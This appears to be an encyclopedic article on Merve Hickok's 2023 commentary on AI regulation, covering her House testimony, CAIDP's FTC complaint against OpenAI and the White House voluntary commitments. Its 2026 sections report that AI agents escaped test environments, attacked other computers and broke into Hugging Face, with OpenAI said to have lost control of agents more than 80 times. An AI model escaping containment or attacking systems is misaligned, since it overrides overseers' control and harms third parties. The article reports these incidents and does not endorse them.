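# Merve Hickok's media commentary on generative AI in 2023

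## Merve Hickok and her part in the AI debate of 2023

Merve Hickok is an AI policy specialist and the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a small Washington nonprofit that the lawyer Marc Rotenberg founded. During 2023, reporters, podcast hosts and a House subcommittee asked her about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt. She wanted regulators to use the powers they already had and Congress to expand those powers. She did not think company promises could replace law, and she wanted people outside the companies to test AI products before their release.

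In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hickok (2023) told Congress that she had been a senior leader at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, responsible for recruitment technologies internationally. She left because she had seen that hiring software could create opportunities for candidates but could also reject them for reasons unrelated to the job. As she read further, she found the same problem in loan applications, tenant screening, mortgage valuation and health services.

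Hickok spent more than 15 years in senior roles at Fortune 100 companies, according to the biography published with her public lecture *AI Regulation* (2025). She also founded AIethicist.org and lectures at the University of Michigan's School of Information. Articles from 2023 give her different titles because she went from chairwoman to president of CAIDP that spring.

### What CAIDP does

CAIDP trains people in AI policy, campaigns, and advises governments. In Carnegie Council's podcast *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* (2023), Hickok said that people from more than 60 countries had graduated from CAIDP's semester-long policy clinics. CAIDP advises the European Union, UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It had also worked for almost three years on an AI treaty at the Council of Europe, where it was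 an official observer. She said it had worked mostly on international policy until 2023, and turned more to the United States as US policymakers took up AI policy.

CAIDP's main publication is a yearly index, *AI and Democratic Values*, which in April 2023 rated 75 countries on 12 metrics. Each metric is a question that researchers answer from a country's public documents and practices, such as whether the government has endorsed the OECD's AI principles, whether the public had a say in the national AI strategy, and whether an independent body can hold agencies to account. CAIDP uses the answers to score and rank the countries, then sorts them into five tiers. Hickok named Canada, Germany and South Korea as the top tier in 2023 and put the United States in the middle. She said the top countries stood out because they had done what they promised. A government that endorses human rights and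 then runs mass surveillance or predictive policing loses points.

The index measures how closely governments follow a particular family of policy documents. Rotenberg helped draft one of them, the OECD principles, so CAIDP is partly grading countries on advice it gives. That doesn't make the scores wrong, but a high score is not evidence that a country's AI systems do less harm. Hickok told a Michigan audience that the metrics stay the same each year, but Rotenberg said on the podcast that CAIDP had adjusted its method to give credit for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which came out after the index began. Scores from different years are therefore a little harder to compare than Hickok suggested.

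### From ChatGPT to the executive order

Her interviews and public statements fall among the main events as follows.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launched ChatGPT, going by the University of Michigan School of Information's *A year of ChatGPT* (2023).
- 8 January 2023: Hickok talked for most of an hour about American and European rules in Lunchtime BABLing's *The Future of AI Regulation in the US & Europe* (2023), a podcast.
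- February: *Wired* quoted her on the ethics of chatbots.
- 8 March: she testified to a House subcommittee.
- Mid-March: OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. With it came a system card, a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards, but little about how the company had built it.
- 30 March: CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to investigate OpenAI. Hickok and Rotenberg had announced the complaint ten days earlier in an open letter, reproduced in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023).
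- Around the end of March: she spoke to Adam Leon Smith on a podcast from BCS, the British professional body for computing, about a week in which Italy banned ChatGPT and over 1,000 experts called for a six-month pause in AI development.
- 13 April: her own school at Michigan published an interview with her.
- 14 July: Hamilton (2023), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*, reported that the agency had opened an investigation.
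- 21 July: seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust, with no penalty for breach. Fortune (2023) reported that they included security testing carried out partly by independent experts. Such testing often takes the form of red-teaming, deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws.
- 27 July: Carnegie Council released its podcast with Hickok and Rotenberg.
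- September: more companies signed the pledges, and *The New York Times* quoted her on them.
- 30 October: President Biden issued an executive order on AI, which Meyer (2023), in *AI is lighting a fire under the data privacy debate*, covered the same day. Hickok welcomed it in *VentureBeat*, as Hindi (2023), in *Biden's order limiting the use of artificial intelligence*, noted.

Most of these press appearances are very short. The University of Michigan School of Information's *When it comes to AI, companies will "push for profit over rights"* (2023) reproduces her *Wired* quotation, a single sentence saying that some things "need to be mandated" because companies without mandates keep breaking things and put profit ahead of rights and communities. The school's *Voices of tech leaders can't be privileged over security of everyday people* (2023) reports that in September she thought the White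 House pledges were not enough. She gave two reporters much the same view seven months apart, for different stories, which is decent evidence that she held it firmly. But each reporter chose a sentence from a longer conversation, and her reasons and qualifications are mostly missing. "Not enough" could mean that the pledges were useless or that they were a fair first step.

The Carnegie Council podcast runs for an hour and covers her reasons much better. But she shared it with Rotenberg, who took several of the questions a reader would most like to hear her answer, including why CAIDP went to the FTC and whether he was optimistic about regulation. His answers are evidence of CAIDP's position and only indirectly of hers. Hickok thanked the host, Wendell Wallach, on air for supporting and reviewing the index, and he never asked about the drawbacks of regulation or whether it could work. The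 university interviews have the same weakness, since the school was presenting its own lecturer. The record therefore shows what she believed but gives little evidence of how she would have defended it against someone who disagreed.

### The House testimony

Hickok testified before the House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation on 8 March 2023. A list of resources on CAIDP's website dates the testimony to 6 March, but the hearing page of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability and the official transcript both give 8 March. The error probably comes from a letter on AI regulation by Rotenberg and Hickok that *The New York Times* published on 6 March.

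The question in the hearing's title was whether the country was ready for a "tech revolution". Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, opened by reading a statement written by ChatGPT. The Democrats had invited Hickok, who testified alongside Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, Aleksander Mądry of MIT and Scott Crowder of IBM. "My brief answer is no," Hickok said, in the transcript published as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in AI* (2023). She said the United States lacked guardrails, the laws it needed, public education, and the expertise in government to manage the consequences of such rapid change.

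Her requests were mostly about government itself. She asked Congress for more hearings, with testimony from people harmed by AI systems as well as from experts. She wanted the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, to finish its long-delayed rules on how those agencies use AI. She also asked for government staff from many disciplines, research capacity beyond a handful of companies and campuses, and legislation. In her written statement, she said the law should make algorithms more transparent, limit their bias and hold technology companies accountable. She called Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for a new agency "a good starting point".

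Schmidt, by contrast, wanted American companies and universities to invent the technology, with Congress working "on the edges where you have misuse". He treated competition with China as the main problem. Mądry favored regulation but warned against rushing it, and suggested that the government begin by asking companies what their systems were for. Nobody on the subcommittee asked Hickok to reply to either of them.

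Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked Hickok what Congress could do about racial bias. She answered that once public and private services all run on AI, errors spread because one system's mistaken decision becomes another's input. A person whom the first system wrongly rejected may then be rejected by the next. If nobody can reproduce the original decision, nobody can trace the fault or hold an organization liable for it. She therefore wanted safeguards from the design stage onward. When Gomez asked whether it was too late for that, she said, "It is not at all."

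Coverage of the hearing shows how the short quotations came about. On its page about the testimony, the Center for AI and Digital Policy collected extracts from four outlets, three of which carried some version of the same sentence about guardrails. The fourth, NTD, listed a possible "Algorithmic Safety Bureau" among her prescriptions, but in her written statement she urged Congress to hear from technical experts who had called for such a bureau, rather than proposing one herself. Given her support for Lieu's agency, she may well have liked the idea.

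In her written statement, Hickok told Congress that the country lacked the laws it needed, and she did not mention the FTC. Twelve days later she and Rotenberg wrote that the FTC already "has the authority to act" against OpenAI. They were relying on the agency's existing authority, meaning powers it can use against AI companies without a new statute. Here the power came from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The two positions are compatible, since an old law may reach some harms and miss others, and the open letter itself called for new laws alongside the investigation. But her testimony gave no sign that CAIDP would soon base its best-known case on a law already in force.

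### AI as a question of rights

Hickok's reason for wanting AI laws is clearest in the April interview, *Artificial intelligence has the power to undermine human rights* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023). She said that AI systems "can undermine every single human right we have globally agreed on" and gave two examples. In the first, an algorithm that values homes learns from past sales and loans, which reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighborhoods. A Black or brown owner may therefore get a lower valuation, a higher interest rate or no loan, though nobody at the bank intended it. In the second, a car insurer's model associates women with higher risk, so the insurer charges a woman more or turns her down.

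She presented both as possibilities and named no lender, insurer or study, so they explain her reasoning better than they prove how common the harm is. Her reasoning has some merit. Someone wrongly denied a loan needs a right to challenge the decision and an agency that will enforce that right, since a more accurate model helps only later applicants. Hickok drew the same conclusion, telling readers to take complaints to the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the housing department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which she said were there "to protect your civil rights".

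Both examples, though, involve scoring systems rather than generative AI. Such systems sort people using past data and were in wide use long before ChatGPT. In the same interview she said the rights to expression, association and privacy were also at risk, but gave no comparable example involving a chatbot. By July she had a separate list of concerns about generative systems. On the Carnegie Council podcast, it included privacy, inaccuracy, cybersecurity, secrecy about training data, and disinformation, which she called one of the biggest challenges for society.

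### Her view of regulation worldwide

In a 2023 seminar at the University of Michigan, Hickok placed American policy in a longer history. She evidently spoke in September or later, because she mentions the African Union's entry into the G20. The university's School of Information released parts of the seminar as *The path to global AI regulations with Merve Hickok* (2024).

Hickok's account begins in 2018 with the Universal Guidelines for AI, a list of 12 norms. Some give rights to individuals, some place duties on organizations, and a few prohibit practices such as secret profiling. The OECD's principles followed in 2019 and won the support of more than 50 countries. In 2021, 193 countries adopted UNESCO's recommendation, and the European Union published a draft AI law. The Council of Europe was also drafting a treaty that any country could join, and Hickok expected it to be "a game changer".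 In the United States, she said, policymakers had hardly thought about AI until the start of 2023, but Congress was now holding almost one hearing a week.

Hickok cared about the distinction between principles and rights. By her count, there were more than 200 sets of AI principles, and every company and country defined them to suit itself. The OECD's principles were voluntary, so it was unclear how governments should carry them out or what would happen if they didn't. CAIDP built its index to measure that gap.

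Hickok's account of the early history differs from Rotenberg's. She said that "my organization" had produced the Universal Guidelines, which then became the foundation of the OECD principles. On the podcast, Rotenberg said he drafted them with Lorraine Kisselburgh and others at around the same time as the OECD work, to address topics the OECD had left out. CAIDP very probably did not exist in 2018, since Hickok described the index as one of its founding activities and said that project began around 2020. Rotenberg's version seems more reliable because he worked on both texts.

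Hickok was more interested in China's rules than most participants in the American debate were. Schmidt had told the House subcommittee that Europe would "lead in regulation and, therefore, not lead in anything else", and had spoken of China almost entirely as a rival. Hickok pointed out that China had been trying out AI rules for several years, most of them about transparency and explainability, and called this a good experiment for everyone else. She did not say whether companies there had met the disclosure requirements, but if they could, it would be harder to argue elsewhere that such requirements were impossible.

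Hickok was less sure about generative AI than her press quotations suggest. She told the seminar that regulators had decades of experience with automated decisions about credit or jobs, and that existing norms had more or less held for those. Generative systems complicated matters because they were so new that "we don't know what we don't know", and she was waiting to see whether the frameworks she had spent years promoting would still fit.

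## The FTC complaint and the case for using existing law

In the Center for AI and Digital Policy's open letter of 20 March 2023, Hickok and Rotenberg wrote that generative AI systems "fabricate and hallucinate" and that nobody could replicate the systems' results. They planned to ask the FTC for a moratorium on new commercial versions of GPT and for rules for the whole generative AI industry. They said they favored growth and innovation but wanted the agency to "hit the pause button" so that institutions, laws and society could catch up.

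At least one claim in the letter went too far. Hickok and Rotenberg wrote that GPT-4 could carry out mass surveillance because it could take in images and link them to people's identities. Ten days later, CAIDP acknowledged in its complaint that OpenAI had reportedly suspended the release of the image feature.

### What CAIDP alleged and requested

The complaint, CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), is 46 pages long. Rotenberg signed it first, as general counsel, and Hickok second, as research director, so it is evidence of her position but not necessarily of her wording. CAIDP called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". It also accused OpenAI of neglecting children's safety and cybersecurity, and of hiding how it had built the model.

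Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. In its system card, the company had written that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes, lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack, and make up facts more convincingly than earlier models. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had released GPT-4 "with full knowledge of these risks".

The other evidence was weaker because much of it concerned different products. The main example on children's safety was My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, which had advised a supposed 13-year-old on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. On extremism, CAIDP cited 2020 research on GPT-3.

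CAIDP measured OpenAI against the FTC's advice to businesses. In 2020 the agency wrote that AI tools should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", and CAIDP argued that GPT-4 was none of these. In 2021 the FTC told companies not to exaggerate what their algorithms could do. In February 2023 it described false claims about AI products as its "bread and butter". On 20 March, the day of the open letter, it said that warning customers about misuse was "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors" and that companies should build safeguards into their products.

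CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, find that the release of GPT-4 violated Section 5, and halt further commercial deployment of GPT. Before any later release, OpenAI would have to follow the FTC's guidance and undergo an independent assessment, and assessments would continue throughout the product's life. CAIDP also wanted a public system for reporting incidents and baseline standards for all generative AI products.

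Hickok's own statement in the CAIDP (2023) press release was milder. She said that she recognized the opportunities and supported research, but that without safeguards against bias and deception there was "a serious risk to businesses, consumers, and public safety". She called the FTC "uniquely positioned" to deal with it. She didn't mention a halt there, though she had asked for one in the letter.

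### The two tests in Section 5

Section 5 contains two separate tests, and a company can fail either one.

- **Deception:** a company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. The point must also be material, meaning that it would affect what the consumer does. A claim with no reasonable basis can count as deceptive too.
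- **Unfairness:** a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. They cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The company need not have said anything false.

In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT displayed some users' private chat histories to other users, and OpenAI had to suspend the history feature. CAIDP wrote only two sentences about the fault and never applied the tests to it, although it is probably the complaint's clearest example of a product failing its customers.

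To prove deception, the FTC would start with what OpenAI had told users about the privacy of their chats. If the company had led them to believe that nobody else could see their histories, that would be material, since people type different things when they think they are alone. CAIDP quoted no such promise, and a bug would not by itself make one deceptive. The FTC would have to show that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for the promise, perhaps because it had never tested the feature properly.

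Unfairness looks easier to prove. Users could not have prevented the fault, and nobody benefited from it, except that OpenAI may have saved some money on testing. The difficulty is proving substantial injury. Exposure could badly hurt someone who had asked about an illness or a legal dispute, but would hardly matter to someone who had asked for a recipe. CAIDP did not say how many people the fault affected or what strangers had seen. It did cite a researcher who had described a way to take over accounts and read billing information. Evidence that criminals had used that method would have made the injury much easier to show.

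Even if the FTC had won on both tests, the obvious remedy would have been better data security for ChatGPT. The fault was in the service around the model, so it's hard to see how it could justify keeping the next version of GPT off the market.

### Problems with the argument

FTC guidance shows how the agency interprets Section 5, but it is not binding law. A company breaks the law by violating Section 5 itself. Some of the guidance is also too vague to violate, such as the 2021 advice to "think about ways to embrace transparency and independence".

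CAIDP's appeal to international principles had a similar weakness. It argued that the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI were "established public policies", which the FTC can consider when it judges unfairness. But the statute, which CAIDP quoted in a footnote, lets the agency use such policies only as supporting evidence, not as the primary basis for a finding. The Universal Guidelines are doubtful even as supporting evidence, since experts and organizations endorsed them but CAIDP pointed to no government that had.

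OpenAI's published warnings weaken the deception claim. CAIDP wanted the FTC to treat GPT-4's false answers as deception, a word it borrowed from a DeepMind paper about language models that cause false beliefs. But Section 5 is about whether the company misled people, and OpenAI had openly written that the model made things up. The FTC could reply that few customers read a system card. CAIDP made a better deception argument elsewhere in the complaint, citing the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They suspected that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on material from its training data, which would have inflated its exam results. If they were right, OpenAI had made a misleading claim about its product.

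The same warnings help the unfairness claim, because they show that OpenAI foresaw the harm and sold the product anyway. OpenAI could answer that a user who knows about false answers can check them, but someone who receives a phishing email written with GPT-4 has never seen OpenAI's warnings and can do nothing about the risk. This is the strongest part of CAIDP's case, though it was incomplete because CAIDP didn't weigh the injuries against the product's benefits, as the unfairness test requires.

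The request for a halt is the hardest to defend. The FTC can open an inquiry to find out whether something is wrong, but to stop a product it has to investigate, find "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and then bring a case in court or through its own administrative process. The Center for AI and Digital Policy points to a 2021 settlement that required a photo app's developer to delete the models it had built, and to a similar 2022 settlement over children's data, but both cases dealt with particular misuses of data. Hickok and Rotenberg wanted a pause so that the law could catch up. It's reasonable to ask Congress for that, but the FTC cannot stop a product on the grounds that a better law may be coming.

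### More agencies than the FTC

Hickok did not expect the FTC to do everything. In an April 2023 University of Michigan School of Information interview, she first mentioned pressing elected representatives for new policies, then advised complaining to several agencies, including the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission.

Several agencies can act at once, without waiting for Congress, because older civil rights laws apply to a decision whatever technology produced it. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act whether a clerk or a model made the choice. If an employer screens applicants with a biased chatbot, it could face action from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and the chatbot's seller could face action from the FTC over its advertising.

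Using existing law depends on people knowing they have something to complain about, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. Agencies also have to respond, and CAIDP itself warned in its April 2023 index that the FTC "has failed to act on several pending complaints" about AI.

In July, Hickok conceded a further limit when she said on the Carnegie Council podcast that the complaint covered only what the FTC could enforce and so left out copyright. CAIDP had already accepted in the complaint that the FTC had no authority over existential risk from AI. Disinformation, one of Hickok's main worries, also fits poorly within the FTC's authority, because a false political story can damage an election without injuring anyone as a consumer.

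### The investigation of 2023

On 18 May, weeks after CAIDP filed its complaint, its research fellow Christabel Randolph told the commissioners at an open meeting that CAIDP had not even received an acknowledgement. On 10 July CAIDP filed a supplement covering new risks, including risks to democracy, and investigations and legal proceedings in nine other countries, among them Italy, Canada and Japan.

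Three days later *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. *FTC investigates OpenAI over data leak and ChatGPT's inaccuracy* (Dissent, 2023) reproduced the start of the story, which reported that the agency had sent the company a 20-page demand for records that week. The inquiry was supposed to stay confidential. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* describes the document as a kind of pre-litigation subpoena and notes that the *Post* published a redacted copy.

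CAIDP presented the FTC's investigation of OpenAI as the one it had requested. CAIDP may have helped prompt it, but nobody outside the agency knows. Wallach, the podcast's host, admired the campaign but said it was "difficult for us to know who else may have prompted the FTC to act". Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* mentions several class actions against OpenAI in the month before. The July supplement is an unlikely cause, since FTC staff are unlikely to have drafted 20 pages of questions within three days of receiving it. The March complaint is a more plausible influence.

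Hickok told Wallach that the FTC was asking about OpenAI's policies, how it developed its models, how it audited and moderated their output, and what it had done about bias, transparency, privacy, safety and deception. She also said, incorrectly, that the agency had "announced" the investigation.

Her list resembles CAIDP's own summary of the demand. The legal question was narrower. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) quotes the FTC as asking whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices, or deceptive practices that put consumers at risk of harm, "including reputational harm". CAIDP had not given reputational harm its own heading. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* adds that the agency asked for OpenAI's advertisements, its disclosures about risks, and any research on what consumers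 understood about its products. These are ordinary requests in a deception case. The FTC appears to have taken up the conventional part of CAIDP's argument, and there is no sign that it considered a halt.

In November CAIDP filed a 37-page second supplement to its complaint and sent a letter to Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair. CAIDP described enforcement abroad and new problems with ChatGPT, and quoted President Biden's promise in his October executive order to enforce existing consumer protection laws. It urged the agency to move the investigation forward and order safeguards.

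### The FTC since 2023

The 2023 inquiry seems to have ended or lapsed without any public result. Other advocates were still asking the agency to act more than a year later. The privacy group EPIC filed a separate complaint, *In re OpenAI*, in October 2024.

Federal policy then turned against broad uses of Section 5. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. The reversal matters for CAIDP's theory because much of its complaint also concerned what other people might do with a general writing tool.

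The FTC continued to examine AI, however. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reported in September 2025 that the agency had ordered OpenAI, Snap and five other companies to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots and limited children's use of them. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders. CAIDP had raised children's safety in 2023, but these orders were for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

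In the summer of 2026 the FTC opened a new investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from test environments and attacked other computers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarizes reports from CBS and ABC, says the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive acts under the FTC Act. CAIDP used the same legal basis in its complaint.

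On 14 October the FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is over 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an anonymous source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also reportedly plans to make senior executives testify. OpenAI said, "We will engage constructively with the FTC" (quoted in Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

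### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials have gone further than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, accusing it of hiding ChatGPT's risks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company the same month. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

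The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes that long predate generative AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, a state counterpart to Section 5 that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money and profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

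California's allegations support a deception claim better than CAIDP's did. In 2023 CAIDP had to argue that OpenAI deceived people about risks it had published. California alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The nuisance claim may also cover people whom consumer law tends to miss, since an attack on the internet can harm people who have never used an OpenAI product.

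OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. Those steps might affect what a court orders OpenAI to do now, but they don't answer the charge that its earlier assurances were false.

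## Company pledges to the White House and her objections to them

On 21 July 2023, about a week after the press revealed the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, the White House took a gentler approach to the industry by announcing eight voluntary commitments. President Biden appeared with the leaders of the seven companies that had agreed to them, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

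### What the companies promised

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a document of about three pages, the companies promised to:

1. red-team new models, using outside experts as well as staff, for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, models copying themselves, and bias;
2. join or set up a forum for common safety standards, and work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
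3. guard the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy), by limiting staff access and watching for insider threats;
4. offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws, or extend existing bounty programs to AI;
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them, and build tools to check whether a company's system made them;
6. publish reports on major new models, covering their abilities, limits, proper uses, safety tests and effects on fairness;
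7. give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy, and protect children;
8. develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens adapt to it.

Some of these promises, such as paying bounties, are easy to check, but others are vague. Under the seventh heading, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it's difficult to imagine what would count as breaking that. The fifth commitment leaves out text, which was most of what ChatGPT produced.

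The promises about particular models covered only future models more powerful than existing ones. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July version applied to models more powerful than the industry's best, of which GPT-4 was one example. A company could therefore have released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still kept its pledge. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best existing model. Neither version covered GPT-4 itself, the subject of CAIDP's complaint to the FTC.

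The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered much the same issues. But the White House set no penalties, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a way to monitor what the companies did.

### Profit and influence

Hickok had commented on company promises five months before these were made. In February, Wired's *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger* paraphrased her as saying that it wasn't enough for companies to regulate themselves and adopt ethics principles, and that protecting human rights meant discussing what was legal. The sentence it quoted, about things that "need to be mandated", didn't specify them. Liability was probably one of them, since she was watching how European lawmakers would assign it for harm involving models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

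She said that companies had put profit first "over and over again", but the article quoted no examples from her. Its account of OpenAI contains a possible example. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over several months, which executives attributed to fear of misuse. In 2020 it documented the training of GPT-3 well, but began selling access less than two months later. It released ChatGPT in 2022 with a blog post and a demo but no technical paper. OpenAI had been cautious by choice, had never promised to keep releasing models slowly, and became less cautious as it acquired products to sell. This fits Hickok's argument fairly well, although some critics had called the staged release of GPT-2 a publicity stunt. If they were right, OpenAI had been less cautious to begin with.

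By July, Hickok was also objecting to closed-door policymaking. When Wallach asked on the Carnegie Council podcast how the United States ranked in CAIDP's index, she replied that American policymaking had become more open for a time but that there were again "closed-door meetings with CEOs, and closed-door briefings with senators". He later asked whether "corporate capture" might stop the government from dealing with AI's risks. She answered that "we do not want this policymaking to be captured by corporations", but did not claim that this had already happened.

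Neither Hickok nor Rotenberg mentioned the White House pledges on the podcast. They probably recorded it after the announcement, because Rotenberg said that a Security Council meeting, held on 18 July, had taken place "last week". Hickok doesn't seem to have commented to the press on the July announcement, though CAIDP may have published a response. She may have had the pledges in mind when she complained about meetings with chief executives. In remarks published by the White House, Biden said that he and Vice President Harris had met most of the same leaders two months earlier, and that Harris had also met civil society leaders to hear their concerns.

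In September, *The New York Times* quoted Hickok in its story about the eight new signatories, and *Deccan Herald* carried the same quotation. She said the companies had "outsized resources" and many ways to influence policymakers, and that "their voices can't be privileged over civil society". The next day, Senator Chuck Schumer was due to host Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other executives at a closed-door meeting on AI.

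Hickok does not judge the pledges in the quotation. The claim that she found them inadequate comes from the University of Michigan School of Information's summary of her views on its website. In its headline, the school also changed "civil society" to the "security of everyday people", which is a rather different thing to put ahead of tech leaders. Given what she had told *Wired*, she very likely did think the pledges inadequate, but the evidence is second-hand.

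Her complaints about profit and influence call for different remedies. If companies abandon their promises when money is at stake, they need monitoring and penalties, largely regardless of who helped write the rules. But turning a pledge into a statute won't fix excessive company influence over the rules, because companies can lobby for a weak statute too. Schumer's meeting was part of an effort to write laws. On the podcast, Hickok repeated her March request for hearings with a wider range of witnesses.

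Keeping companies at a distance was difficult in practice. In March Hickok had told Congress that the government lacked the expertise to manage AI. Much of that expertise was inside the companies, so officials who wanted to know what red-teaming could find had to ask people who did it. Hickok wanted the government to stop giving companies better access than everyone else, but she didn't propose shutting them out. In the long run, the government staff and public research capacity she had requested would make officials less dependent on them.

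### Arguments for the pledges

Few people claimed that the pledges were sufficient. Biden called them "a promising step" and said that managing the risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". EPIC (2023) said the same day that voluntary commitments were not enough and that the administration agreed. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step toward binding regulation. Hickok would therefore not have been disagreeing with Biden if she thought the pledges inadequate. The disagreement was over whether they would help Congress pass a law or give it an excuse not to.

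Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation were the most enthusiastic. In a statement published by the think tank ITIF, they argued that AI was developing so fast that governments should use "soft law", meaning commitments that companies and officials can write and revise much more quickly than legislation. The change of scope between July and September supports their argument, because it closed a serious gap in less than two months, and Congress is unlikely to have amended a statute in that time. However, the vague wording about children and about trust and safety teams did not change. Castro and Omaar also urged the administration to persuade the European Union to avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as its AI Act. They saw soft law partly as a substitute for binding rules, the use that Hickok had most reason to fear.

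Brandie Nonnecke, then director of a technology policy center at Berkeley, made a better case for the pledges from Hickok's point of view. *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023) starts from the premise that American legislation often stalls, so pledges may be the strongest measure available. Nonnecke argued that testing and public reporting would produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence. A broken promise might also help the agency, since a company that advertises outside testing and then skips it may have deceived its customers. That would give the pledges some legal force, but only where a company had promised something definite.

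Nonnecke's legal argument was that a law making AI companies open their data and models to the public might violate their free speech rights. A court had struck down a Maryland law for compelling speech because it made online platforms publish information about political advertisements. A voluntary promise would avoid this problem. The argument against forced publication is serious, but of the things Hickok had asked Congress for in March (more transparency, less bias, and accountability for technology companies), only transparency clearly risks being struck down for that reason.

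The companies promised outsiders only a role in red-teaming, a chance to win bounties and, in the fifth commitment, tools for detecting AI-generated content. Nonnecke also thought, mistakenly, that they had promised auditors and researchers access to data and models, but acknowledged that companies had financial reasons to make their own reports look good.

### What the companies did

For the first anniversary of the pledges, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and every company except Inflection replied. Hindi (2024), in *Hickok*, reports that Hickok reviewed the replies and saw "some good practices towards their own products", but told the magazine that the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on good governance or protecting rights at large. The headline of Hindi's piece attributes a harsher and different claim to her, that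 companies were nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI. The description of the commitments as "a good first step" is also Hindi's.

Hickok held the companies to a wider standard than the one they had accepted. A company could have kept all eight commitments without giving a rejected borrower or job applicant any way to challenge the decision. The companies might fairly have replied that they never promised to provide one, but Hickok saw the lack of such a promise as a reason to want a law.

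Wang and colleagues later checked whether the companies had kept their promises. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked; leaks and news reports did not count.

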